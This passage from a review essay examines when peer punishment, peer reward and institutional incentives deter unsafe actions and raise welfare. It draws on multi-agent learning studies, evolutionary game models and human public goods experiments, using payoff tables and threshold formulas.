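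The agents did not discover the danger either; the experimenters knew which berry was poisonous and built that knowledge into the rule. Köster and colleagues compare this to the custom in some Latin American communities of adding ash to maize when cooking. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents the disease pellagra, but people who follow the custom generally cannot explain why they do it. Similarly, an agent that avoids the berry because of the beam has not learned that the berry is poisonous, and might start eating it again if the punishment stopped.

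Peers were necessary partly because the game did not show agents their own marks. In the 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues explain that an agent that could see its own mark would trivially solve the credit-assignment problem. If so, a warning without a penalty might have taught the same lesson and saved the 20 points the group lost with each penalty.

The experimenters also rewarded agents for punishing. An agent that hit a marked target gained a net 15 points, nearly as much as from eating four healthy berries. In the populations without a taboo, which had no such reward, agents stopped hitting one another fastest. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would arise without it. The experiment therefore shows that peers can teach a useful rule when enforcement is rewarded from outside, but not that they would enforce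 it at a loss to themselves. The reward did not depend on the rule's purpose, so agents could have learned to enforce a harmful rule in the same way. In other models, including one by Vinitsky and colleagues, agents develop the norms themselves.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, object to this class of models because small changes in the researcher's chosen payoffs can dramatically change the result. Köster is a co-author, and the 2022 paper is one of their examples. In the foraging game, if hitting a marked agent earned less than 20 points instead of 35, punishing would lose points and agents would have no reason to learn to do it. Leibo and colleagues propose modelling people as something like language models, which act by predicting what a person like them would do in their situation. They argue that this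 explains norms more simply, without a researcher having to specify rewards.

### Better lone learners and language-model newcomers

The populations without a taboo failed partly because the problem is difficult and partly because of the learning methods of 2020. Köster and colleagues trained their agents on sequences of 100 steps, the same length as the delay. A sequence that included the poisonous berry therefore ended before the first loss, and the agent could connect the two only through its network's memory of earlier sequences or its predictions about later ones.

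Researchers have since found better ways for a lone agent to trace delayed effects. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) added a network to IMPALA, the kind of algorithm that Köster and colleagues had used. The network learns how much each past situation contributes to a later reward, and the agent receives that predicted contribution as an immediate reward. In a game of catching 20 balls with all points awarded at the end, their agent learned to catch every ball. Ordinary IMPALA averaged 13, even with over three times as much training.

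This method might not transfer directly to the berry problem. Raposo and colleagues assume that an action affects reward at a single later moment, whereas the poison lowers the value of every berry eaten afterward.

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a record of each episode and identify the earlier events that explained a reward. Their program then moved the reward back to those events without changing the total. They tested this in Crafter, a survival game in which agents gather materials and make tools. Agents received the reward for these achievements only at the end. A standard learner did little better than random play. Agents trained with the moved rewards did learn, and in episodes of up to 1,000 steps they scored about twice as much as agents using another language-model method.

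A language model can use general knowledge to work out that making tools requires materials, but not which colour of berry is poisonous. It would have to detect in the record that rewards fell 100 steps after the agent ate a certain colour. Neither method has a published result on the foraging game, so it is unknown how much peer punishment would add to modern individual learning.

Language-model agents may have to work out a group's rules from a few interactions rather than a billion steps of training. In *Normative Modules*, a 2024 paper, an apparently authoritative institution told agents to pick apples, but the existing agents ignored it and criticised anyone who picked apples. When the group had five existing agents, a newcomer with a component for inferring the group's norms almost stopped picking apples, while a newcomer without it kept picking them despite the criticism.

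In a harder test, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026, *Reading the Room*) had a newcomer join two agents who were discussing difficult exam questions. The two agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. A newcomer that broke the rule received only the words "No response." Even when newcomers could look back at their last ten discussions, they mostly failed to follow the rule, though doing so would have improved their answers.

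Adding a component to infer the rule helped, but newcomers then also copied habits that no one enforced. Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage this by limiting answers to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers kept the habits and became worse at both following the rule and answering the questions. Both scores fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model at following rules. The penalty created a credit-assignment problem of its own for these newcomers, because they could not tell from a refusal which part of the answer had caused it.

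## When does a peer's reward or penalty deter, and who pays for it?

Without the kind of payment that the foraging game offered for punishing, peers must cover the cost of enforcement themselves. Nguyen and colleagues model this with four kinds of player:

- Plain safe players act safely and do nothing else.
- Unsafe players always act unsafely.
- Punishers act safely and pay $\epsilon_P$ to take $\delta_P$ from each unsafe partner.
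- Rewarders act safely and pay $\epsilon_R$ to give $\delta_R$ to each safe partner.

With the payoffs of the earlier two-player game, the player in each row earns the following against each kind of partner.

| | Plain safe | Unsafe | Punisher | Rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain safe** | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 + $\delta_R$ |
| **Unsafe** | 2 | 0 | 2 − $\delta_P$ | 2 |
| **Punisher** | 1 | −1 − $\epsilon_P$ | 1 | 1 + $\delta_R$ |
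| **Rewarder** | 1 − $\epsilon_R$ | −1 | 1 − $\epsilon_R$ | 1 − $\epsilon_R$ + $\delta_R$ |

### How many punishers it takes

Players meet partners at random, and a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average. Let y, z and w be the shares of unsafe players, punishers and rewarders. A plain safe player earns $1 - 2y + \delta_R w$ on average, because an unsafe partner lowers its payoff by 2 and a rewarder raises it by $\delta_R$. An unsafe player earns $2 - 2y - \delta_P z$. The advantage of the unsafe action, F, is the difference:

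$$F = 1 - \delta_P z - \delta_R w$$

The 1 is the actor's gain from an unsafe action when nobody punishes or rewards. Penalties lower the payoff of the unsafe action, and rewards raise the payoff of the safe one. When F is negative, a plain safe player earns more than an unsafe one. Without rewarders, this happens when punishers make up more than one third of the population if the penalty is 3, or more than two thirds if it is 1.5. If the penalty is 1 or less, no number of punishers is enough.

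These punishers catch every unsafe partner. If a punisher instead notices an unsafe action with probability q, the expected penalty falls to $q\delta_P$ and the required share of punishers rises to $1/(q\delta_P)$. With a penalty of 3, punishers who miss half of all unsafe actions must make up more than two thirds of the population to deter them. If they notice only one in three, they cannot deter unsafe actions even when everyone punishes.

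Deterrence also weakens when punishers mistakenly penalise safe partners, because acting safely no longer fully protects a player. If they do this with probability m and there are no rewarders, the advantage becomes $F = 1 - (q - m)\delta_P z$. Punishers who catch 90% of unsafe actions need a share of 37% if they never penalise safe partners, but 56% if they penalise 30% of them.

### Why a few punishers cannot start deterrence

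F leaves out the cost of punishing. A punisher earns $\epsilon_P y$ less than a plain safe player, so it can lose ground even when its penalties make unsafe actions unprofitable. In a population of only unsafe players and punishers, the punishers spread only if their share exceeds

$$z^* = \frac{1 + \epsilon_P}{\delta_P + \epsilon_P}$$

With a cost of 1 and a penalty of 3, punishers spread only if they make up more than half of the population. At 10%, they average −1.7 points per game while unsafe players average −0.1, so the punishers die out. Raising the penalty lowers the threshold slowly. If an unsafe action gains the actor 1 point, the penalty must exceed 39 points for a 5% minority of punishers to spread.

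Punishers do better if they cluster, because they then mostly meet one another. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated players on a grid who met only their four neighbours. When an institution penalised unsafe players and peer penalties were large relative to the payoff punishers gave up to impose them, the safe players who survived were mostly punishers and rewarders in compact clusters.

Agents that learn from their own payoffs can also face a sharp threshold. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 agents on a grid and trained them with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action. An unsafe action gained an agent only 0.1 points per partner. The agents chose whether to act safely, but not whether to punish. In each round, every safe agent had a 20% chance of punishing all its unsafe neighbours. This resembles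 imperfect detection, although an agent that punished never missed an unsafe neighbour.

Without punishment, about 47% of agents acted safely. When punishers lost 0.4 points per target, a penalty of 0.62 reduced safe actions to almost zero, but a penalty of 0.63 eventually brought them to a high level. A weak penalty was worse than none because an agent could avoid losing points for punishing others only by acting unsafely. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings could end at either level.

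### Who pays as safety spreads

A punisher pays only when it meets an unsafe partner, whereas a rewarder pays only when it meets a safe one. Their average costs per game are therefore $\epsilon_P y$ and $\epsilon_R(1 - y)$. If each act of punishing or rewarding costs 1 point, the costs move in opposite directions:

| Unsafe players | Punisher's cost | Rewarder's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
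| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Punishers thus lose less payoff as punishment succeeds. When no unsafe players remain, punishers and plain safe players earn the same, so selection neither removes punishers nor maintains them. Their share can then drift below the level needed for deterrence without reducing anyone's payoff. Whenever a few unsafe players appear, punishers give up some of their payoff to deter them, while plain safe players benefit without contributing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how this second-order free-riding lets safe players who do not punish gradually displace those who do, leaving the population vulnerable to free-riders again.

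Rewarders lose points more steadily than punishers. Suppose everyone is a rewarder, and each gives up 1 point to give a safe partner 3. Each then earns 3 points per game. An unsafe newcomer would earn only 2, so the rewards deter it. But a newcomer that acts safely and gives no rewards would earn 4, because it still receives them. Such players therefore spread until fewer than a third of the population gives rewards, and unsafe actions again earn more than safe ones.

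Rewarders also have difficulty spreading when they are rare. Among unsafe players they give almost no rewards, but they still earn −1 per game while the unsafe players earn 0. With these payoffs, in a population of only rewarders and unsafe players, rewarders must make up more than half to spread, the same threshold as for punishers.

### What people do

In these models, costly punishment disappears unless it benefits the punisher, but people punish even when it doesn't. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or invest in a shared project. Every invested token returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the investor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. The ratio of loss to gain is 1 to 2, as in the two-player game, and free-riding is the unsafe action.

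In half the rounds, players could then see one another's contributions and assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, but three cost 4 and ten cost 30, so punishment was cheaper when several players shared it. If three members invested everything, the fourth could earn 44 tokens by investing nothing, compared with 32 by also investing everything. One point from each of the others would cost each of them 1 token and reduce the 44 to 30.8, less than the fourth member would have earned by investing.

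The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens. "Partners" stayed in one group for ten rounds, while the program reshuffled "strangers" every round.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had received a penalty, which suggests that players expected others to punish. The further a player fell below the group's average contribution, the more penalty points they received. Among partners, 89% of the penalties on players who had held something back led the target to contribute more in the next round. However, the early penalties left groups earning about 40% less in the first round than they did without punishment. Partners earned more with punishment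 only from the fourth round, and strangers only from the ninth.

Fehr and Gächter found similar behaviour in extra sessions where no two players met more than once, so players were not punishing to improve how a partner treated them later. They attribute the punishment to anger. In a separate questionnaire, 33 people imagined meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the others gave 14 to 18, and their median anger was 6 on a 7-point scale. An artificial agent trained only on its own payoff has no such motive unless its designers add one.

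The laboratory experiments also kept punishers anonymous, which protected them from retaliation. A field experiment in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) found that people did not punish serious violations more than minor ones. People worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious, so punishment may be weakest where the group most needs it.

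A much larger study found a smaller effect on contributions. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) covered 7,100 people playing under 360 combinations of rules. Allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. In a model built to predict a group's earnings under punishment, players' ability to chat added most to the accuracy, and the size of a penalty relative to its cost added almost nothing.

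This result may still be consistent with the deterrence condition, in which the size of the penalty matters as much as the share of punishers, because the model predicted earnings rather than contributions. A larger penalty can deter more free-riding but also destroy more earnings. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may not have learned the true effect of penalty size. They also suggest that chat helps groups agree on what to punish and coordinate who punishes.

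### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy for second-order free-riding is to penalise safe players who leave the punishing to others. When peers impose these extra penalties, they lose some of their own payoff, and this added loss does not fade as unsafe actions disappear. Each punisher would also rather leave this extra task to someone else.

A shared fund avoids part of this problem. Members pay in before anyone misbehaves, so the group can see who has not paid even when everybody acts safely. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, safe players who did not support enforcement paid the same fine as defectors. Fining these safe players usually cost peer punishers extra, while under the fund a single tax covered the fines for both groups. But members must keep paying into the fund even when there is nobody to punish.

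Someone also has to run the fund. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) put a leader in charge of five followers. In each of 15 rounds, followers chose whether to contribute to a project and whether to give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could spend 20 tokens to take 40 from a follower, and kept any tokens left unspent.

Contributions averaged more than 80% in 8 of 27 groups with follower support, but in none of the 18 groups where the leader's money came from outside. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two systems, because groups with follower support tended to do either very well or very badly.

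The outcome depended on whom the leader punished. Ten leaders punished followers who did not contribute and also those who did not pay the leader. Their groups contributed most, and these leaders earned more than the seven who punished only non-contributors and so received little payment. Five leaders punished only followers who did not pay them. They earned an average of 42.8 tokens more than their followers, compared with 5.2 more for leaders who punished on both grounds. Paying a leader can therefore fund extortion as well as deterrence. Leaders chose their own approach, so some of these differences may reflect the groups they led.

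### Reputation

Punishers could also make up what they lose by punishing if others preferred to deal with them. In the four-strategy model, a punisher does at least as well as a plain safe player if its reputation adds at least $\epsilon_P y$ to its payoff per game. This amount is small in a safe population, but punishers there have few chances to show that they punish. The silly rules in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model could help by giving punishers harmless violations to punish.

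The evidence that reputation motivates punishment is mixed. Fehr and Gächter hid who had punished whom, and players still punished, so people will punish without a reputation to gain. Ozono and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether reputational benefits can explain costly punishment. A reputation for punishing can also attract retaliation. Alsobay and colleagues found that, in groups that could chat, longer games made punishment more effective, but the increase was smaller when players could see one another's earnings and penalties. They suggest retaliation as a possible reason but did not test it.

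### Paying enforcers

An institution can cover the cost of punishing by paying each punisher α more per game than it pays a plain safe player. The punisher then earns more than the plain safe player whenever α exceeds $\epsilon_P y$, the cost of punishing times the fraction of players who are unsafe. If punishing costs 1 point, a payment of 0.25 is enough as long as fewer than 25% of players are unsafe. The payment also stops drift from replacing punishers with plain safe players once everyone is safe, because punishers then earn strictly more.

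Starting deterrence takes a far larger payment. With a penalty of 3, a payment of 0.25 only lowers the share of punishers needed against unsafe players from 50% to about 44%. A lone punisher could spread only if the payment exceeded 2 points per game. Paying all safe players equally would not reduce second-order free-riding, because safe players who don't punish would still avoid the cost of punishing.

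In the grid simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, paying only plain safe players produced about as many safe players as having no institution. Paying both punishers and rewarders worked best. But the payment was only 1 point, while an unsafe player gained 2 points against a safe partner, so a larger payment to plain safe players might have helped.

People may cooperate less when a punisher is paid to punish. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player chose between keeping $20 and splitting it equally with another. In some versions, a third player could then take away some of the first player's money. About 58% of players split the money when there was no punisher, 59% with an unpaid punisher and 49% with one who received a bonus for punishing.

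In a repeated version, paid punishers penalised 72% of selfish choices and 23% of fair ones, while unpaid punishers penalised 51% and 8%. In the model, deterrence depends on the gap between the two rates, which was 49 percentage points with payment and 43 without. Sharing fell in the first paid round, before anyone had experienced a penalty, even though the larger gap should have made players fairer.

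Alam and Rai argue that payment made players doubt the punisher's motives and see the game as a contest for money. Even when a program punished all selfish choices and no fair ones, players with a supposedly paid punisher shared less throughout eight rounds. Allowing punishers to penalise only selfish choices largely removed the difference. The foraging game had a similar safeguard, because agents earned points only for hitting marked targets. A punisher's motives may not affect how artificial agents behave, but the agents would still have less reason to act safely if paid punishers penalised safe agents too.

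### Third parties whose pay depends on behaviour

Payments can also vary with how safely the population behaves. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, separate the players from a population of third parties. Each third party watches one player and decides beforehand whether to pay to fine that player for an unsafe action. It also receives a payoff that depends on this decision and on what the player does.

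If these payoffs give third parties no net reason either to punish or to hold back, the share of punishers never changes. Everyone ends up acting safely if that share starts above the gain from an unsafe action divided by the fine, and unsafely if it starts below. With a gain of 1 and a fine of 3, the dividing line is again one third. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether third parties who punish do better than those who do not, after costs:

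| | Punishers do better when players act unsafely | Punishers do worse when players act unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishers do better when players act safely** | Everyone acts safely and every third party punishes | All safe with full punishment, or all unsafe with none, depending on the start |
| **Punishers do worse when players act safely** | Safety and punishment rise and fall in endless cycles | Safety and punishment both disappear |

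A bounty for catching unsafe agents could produce the cycles. Suppose the bounty more than covers the cost of imposing a fine, but punishers also pay a small amount to stay ready. When unsafe actions are common, third parties start punishing and players become safer. Punishers then earn few bounties but still pay to stay ready, so they stop punishing and unsafe actions return. A retainer that covered the cost of staying ready, even in safe periods, would break the cycle.

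Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback from the environment can produce punishment without any other mechanism. But they assume the payoffs that make punishing worthwhile and do not explain who would provide them. Third parties in their model never fine a safe player, and the researchers say that antisocial punishment might change the result. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025) reports that when the players in a public goods game do the punishing themselves, feedback only partly reduces second-order free-riding, and only under certain conditions.

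## Does deterring unsafe actions raise population welfare?

Deterrence leaves a population better off only if it prevents more harm than enforcement causes. In the earlier example of 100 two-player games, with a cost of 1 and a penalty of 3, punishment raised welfare only if it prevented more than 80% of unsafe actions.

More generally, suppose each unsafe action lowers the population's total by $h$ before any punishment. If $u_0$ unsafe actions happen without punishment and $u_1$ happen with it, punishment raises welfare when

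$$u_1(h + \epsilon + \delta) < u_0 h$$

With $h = 20$ and the same cost and penalty, preventing just over one unsafe action in six is enough. The penalty has to outweigh the actor's gain, not the harm to others, so punishment is most worthwhile against actions that do great harm for a small gain. (In a technology race, some risks are worth taking, and deterring those can itself lower welfare.)

### Why punishment can bring more safety and less welfare

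Han and colleagues compared peer punishment with peer reward in populations of 50 players, using the payoffs of the two-player game. Each population had plain safe players, unsafe players and either punishers or rewarders. A punisher or rewarder gave up 1 point to apply an incentive, and its impact on the recipient ranged from 0 to 5 points.

At each step, one randomly chosen player can change its strategy. In 1% of steps, it switches to another strategy at random. Otherwise, it compares its payoff with another player's and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if that player earns more. Because the random switches never stop, no strategy takes over permanently, but in the long run the population spends a predictable share of its time in each possible mix of strategies. Han and colleagues calculated those shares and used them to average the number of safe players and the total payoff.

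Punishment usually produced more safe players than reward, especially when its impact was large and players responded weakly to differences in payoff, but reward usually produced higher welfare. Welfare generally rose as rewards grew and fell as penalties grew.

With a cost of 1 and an impact of 3, as before, a punisher and an unsafe player score a total of −3 points, while two rewarders score a total of 6. Two unsafe players score a total of 0, so replacing one of them with a punisher makes the pair safer but lowers its total by 3 points.

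These sums matter most when incentives barely change behaviour. With the weakest response to payoffs that Han and colleagues tried (β = 0.001), players copied one another almost at random, and each strategy averaged about a third of the population. About two-thirds of players therefore acted safely even when the incentive had no impact at all. As a rough illustration, take a population with exactly a third of each strategy and pair the players at random. The average total per pair is then:

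| Impact of the incentive | With punishers | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.11 |

Unsafe actions are equally common in every cell of this table, so larger penalties only remove more points and larger gifts only add more.

When players responded more strongly to payoffs, a larger penalty prevented some unsafe actions, but in most of the settings this did not make up for the lost points. Punishment did even worse when random switches were more frequent, because these switches kept producing unsafe players to punish. With a very strong response to payoffs (β = 1), few players acted safely under either incentive, even at an impact of 5.

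### How much of reward's advantage comes from cheap gifts

Reward does well in this model partly because 1 point spent can give the recipient 3. If it gives the recipient only 1 point (an impact of 1), two rewarders end with 2 points between them, the same as two plain safe players. The table's figure for rewarders at that impact is 1.33, the same as an average pair would earn with no incentives. Reward still does better than punishment in that row, but only because gifts leave the total unchanged while penalties reduce it.

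The exchange rate also affects whether reward can keep a population safe. If everyone is a rewarder, each player earns $1 + \delta_R - \epsilon_R$, while an unsafe newcomer earns 2 and receives no gifts. The rewarders do better only if each gift gives the recipient over 1 point more than it takes from the giver. If the recipient gains only what the giver loses, the rewarders earn 1 each and unsafe behavior spreads, however large the gifts are.

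Whether the result carries over depends on what agents can give one another. Idle computing time may be worth far more to the agent that receives it than to the one that gives it up, but a payment in money usually isn't.

In the human experiments of Alsobay and colleagues, the exchange rate was much lower, with each coin spent on a reward giving the recipient between 0.5 and 1.5 coins. Groups that could punish still tended to earn more if they could also reward. Some of this gain may again come from the exchange rate, though to a smaller extent, because their measure of earnings includes any extra coins that rewards create.

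### How large an institution's incentive should be

Han and colleagues also studied an institution that either adds a fixed amount to the payoff of safe players or takes it from unsafe players. Rewards and fines that changed payoffs by the same amount produced the same level of safety, because players copy one another according to the difference between their payoffs. Adding 1.2 points to a safe player's payoff changes that difference as much as taking 1.2 from an unsafe player's.

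Rewards left the population better off than if everyone had acted unsafely, and did so across a much wider range of costs and impacts than fines. Fines improved welfare on the same comparison only if they took more than 2 points from unsafe players for every point the institution spent.

The incentive that maximized welfare was often too small to make everyone act safely. When each point spent on rewards delivered 0.7 points, welfare peaked at an impact of about 1.2, with roughly 50% of players acting safely. When each point spent on fines removed 3 points, welfare peaked at an impact of about 1.6, with roughly 80% acting safely.

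Rewarding players who are already safe helps explain the lower figure. At an efficiency of 0.7, the institution spends 1.71 points to raise a player's payoff by 1.2, a net loss of 0.51. A safe player adds only 1 point to the population's total, so the loss cancels about half of that contribution. Raising the payoff by 2.33 points would cancel all of it. Stronger rewards convert more unsafe players, but the institution must also give the larger reward to everyone who was already safe.

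If recipients gain more from rewards than givers give up, larger rewards always increase welfare, which follows from the assumption that giving creates value. If the two amounts are equal, Han and colleagues found that welfare rises until the reward is large enough to make players act safely, then levels off.

In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the best incentive mathematically. They proved that it is either zero or close to a simple target. In the Donation Game, where a safe player gives up $c$ so that its partner gains $b$, the target spending on each safe player is

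$$\theta_\infty = \frac{1}{a}\left(c + \frac{b}{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $a$ is the efficiency of the reward. The second term is a small correction: a safe player cannot be its own partner, so it meets slightly fewer safe players than an unsafe one does. With the payoffs of the two-player game, 100 players and an efficiency of 0.8, the target is about 1.28 points. The player receives 1.02 of these, which exactly cancels its gain from acting unsafely. The more sharply players respond to payoffs, the closer the best reward comes to this target, unless it is zero.

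A similar formula applies to fines, but the best choice was often to spend nothing on them. To find a case where fining helped, Nguyen and colleagues used a game in which a safe player gives up 0.2 points and its partner gains 5, a ratio of 1 to 25 instead of 1 to 2. This fits the earlier condition, since the harm from an unsafe action in this game is very large compared with the actor's gain.

They also compared rewards with fines that have the same impact. With 100 players and equal efficiency, rewards give at least as much welfare as fines at every size of incentive, provided at least about 9% of the spending on rewards reaches the recipient.

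However, Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only over periods when safe and unsafe players coexist, leaving out the time after one type has taken over. Once everyone is safe, an institution has nobody to fine, but it must keep giving rewards. In the example above, these rewards lose 0.26 points per player in every game, so leaving out the safe periods favours reward.

The same choice probably affects which incentive is best. Safe and unsafe players coexist longest when neither has an advantage, as at the target, so the total includes more rounds there. This would explain why the two studies disagree about rewards that give the recipient exactly what the giver gives up. Nguyen and colleagues found that welfare falls again once the reward passes a certain size, whereas Han and colleagues, who averaged over all periods, found that it levels off. The target is a good guide to the smallest incentive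 that removes the gain from an unsafe action, but it is weaker evidence about what is best for a population that stays safe for a long time.

### Supporting or fining the enforcers

An institution can also target the peers who enforce, and might want to discourage them if it regards private penalties as vigilantism or private gifts as bribery. In their August 2026 study of the four-strategy model, Nguyen and colleagues modelled an institution that pays or fines different combinations of strategies, including punishers and rewarders.

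On the grid, paying enforcers raised both safety and welfare, while paying only safe players who did not enforce raised neither. Punishers contributed more to safety and rewarders more to welfare. When the institution already paid rewarders, also paying punishers added almost nothing to welfare. Raising the cost of enforcement from 0 to 1 point reduced welfare by as much as raising its impact from 2 to 3 points increased it.

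Payments to plain safe players may not always fail. Nguyen and colleagues also analysed a population in which players meet at random. In that population, a payment of 1 point to plain safe players exactly cancelled the gain from acting unsafely. From most starting points the population moved towards plain safety, although nothing kept it there. On the grid, the same payment was too small to cancel the gain.

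When the institution fined punishers, alone or together with rewarders, safe players almost disappeared at every cost and impact tested. There were fewer of them than with no institution. Punishers act safely themselves, so fining them removes both safe players and the enforcement they provide. Fining only rewarders reduced safety less, but lowered welfare about twice as much as fining only punishers.

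Of the fines, only those on unsafe players made the population safer, and their effect on welfare varied more than that of any other policy. A fine of 1 point lowers the total by 2. This loss is worthwhile if the fine changes behaviour, but 1 point was again too little to cancel the gain from exploiting a safe partner. Where most players stayed unsafe, the institution kept spending money to reduce their payoffs.

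Even the best policy on fines often achieved little. With a peer cost of 0.6 and an impact of 3, the share of safe players still fell from three-quarters to less than a quarter. With an impact of 1 or less, safe players died out no matter whom the institution fined. Larger fines might work better, but Nguyen and colleagues did not compare fines of different sizes on the grid.

### Whether the cost of punishment fades

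In these models, unsafe players keep appearing or never go away, so punishers keep losing payoff by penalizing them. But people can learn to expect a penalty and avoid it, and once everyone believes the threat, punishers lose very little by maintaining it. If this happens, a short experiment would record the losses from establishing the threat and miss most of the benefit.

In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton had fixed groups play a public goods game for 50 rounds. Players who could punish earned a lot more than those who could not, partly because they contributed more and partly because they needed little punishment. Gächter told Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that "punishment just works as a threat". According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players tried to free-ride at the end of the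 game and others punished with impunity, as nobody had to worry about later rounds.

Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could punish only once per round, and anonymously, so they could not take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, ran 30-round versions with and without this protection from revenge. Each of the 30 groups had four players, who received 20 tokens per round and could invest them in a shared project on the same terms as in the earlier experiment. A player earned 20 tokens per round if nobody invested and 32 if everyone invested everything. Taking 3 tokens from another player cost the punisher 1.

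In one version, players could punish once per round, and their identification numbers changed every round. In another, they kept their numbers and could punish one another repeatedly within a round, which let them retaliate or penalise others for failing to punish. The table shows average earnings per player and round. The loss to punishment is the difference between these earnings and what the group's investments would have yielded without punishment.

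| | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 | Lost to punishment, rounds 1–15 | Lost to punishment, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 23.53 | 22.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment without retaliation | 23.55 | 27.69 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Punishment with retaliation | 23.45 | 24.34 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Without retaliation, the loss to punishment fell by about two-thirds, and in the second half players earned 5 tokens per round more than those who could not punish. With retaliation, players invested nearly as much, but some got into feuds, and the loss fell by only a quarter. Even late in the game, they did not earn significantly more than players who could not punish. The difference between the two punishment versions wasn't significant either, but each had only ten groups, so harm from retaliation is plausible but uncertain.

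A longer experiment gave a less favourable result, even though players had only one chance to punish per round. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024), groups of four played 40 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In the first seven rounds, groups with punishment earned about 14 lab dollars per round less than groups without it. In the last seven, they earned 6 more per round, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

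Punishment had not become rare by then. In the last seven rounds, groups with punishment contributed 31 lab dollars more per round than groups without it, which should have raised their earnings by about 19. They earned only 6 more, so punishment still cost them about 13 per round, compared with 22 at the start. Even if the late gain was real, it would take more than two late rounds to make up for the loss in one early round.

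Sparks and colleagues also let players send one another free disapproval ratings that took nothing from the recipient. Contributions rose at first, but by the end they were no higher than in groups with no feedback, apparently because players had learned that disapproval had no consequences. Free warnings may therefore need to be backed by at least an occasional penalty to have a lasting effect.

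A threat also lowers welfare if players carry it out by mistake. Suppose everyone in the two-player game is a safe punisher, but each player wrongly punishes its partner with probability $m$. Each mistake removes 4 points, so the pair's total falls from 2 to $2 - 8m$ on average. For as long as the game continues, an error rate of 5% removes a fifth of the total, and a rate of 25% removes all of it.

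Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, gave players incentives for a limited period and then withdrew them. Monetary penalties produced the highest contributions while they were in place, but the effects of rewards persisted much more strongly afterwards. An institution that can offer incentives only for a while might therefore prefer rewards, even if penalties deter more at first.

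### When punishment does not pay for itself

The best-known evidence against punishment comes from *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), in which 104 people played repeated two-player games with a 75% chance of continuing after every round. A player could cooperate, giving up 1 point so that the partner gained 2 or 3, or defect, taking 1 point from the partner. In some sessions a player could also punish, giving up 1 point to take 4 from the partner.

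| Partner's gain from cooperation | Cooperative moves, no punishment | Cooperative moves, punishment available | Punishing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish increased cooperation but made no significant difference to average payoffs. Each punishing move removed 5 points from the pair's combined payoff, as much as five cooperative moves added when cooperating gave the partner 2 points. In that version, the total payoff per 100 moves was about 14 points with the option to punish and 21 without it. When cooperating gave the partner 3 points, the total was about 90 with the option and 86 without it.

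Individual punishers did badly. In the version with the smaller gain, the five players who earned most never punished anyone. Successful players tended to answer a defection by defecting, while unsuccessful ones paid to punish, which sometimes led to a series of reprisals. Dreber and colleagues found the same pattern in the last quarter of the games, so practice did not remove it. But the games lasted only about three rounds on average, and Dreber and colleagues accept that punishment might raise payoffs in longer ones.

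*When Punishment Pays* raises a different objection. With a single partner, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the defector, so there is little need for a separate penalty. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing also hurts everyone who behaved well, whereas a penalty can single out the offender. Players in the experiment also had to give up their chance to cooperate to punish someone, which most public goods games don't require. The result is therefore better evidence about pairs than about populations.

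The broadest evidence comes from Alsobay and colleagues, who measured earnings on a scale from 0 (what players earn if nobody contributes) to 1 (what they earn if everyone contributes fully). In their first set of games, allowing punishment raised contributions but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set, which repeated each combination of rules 8 to 12 times, earnings were 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

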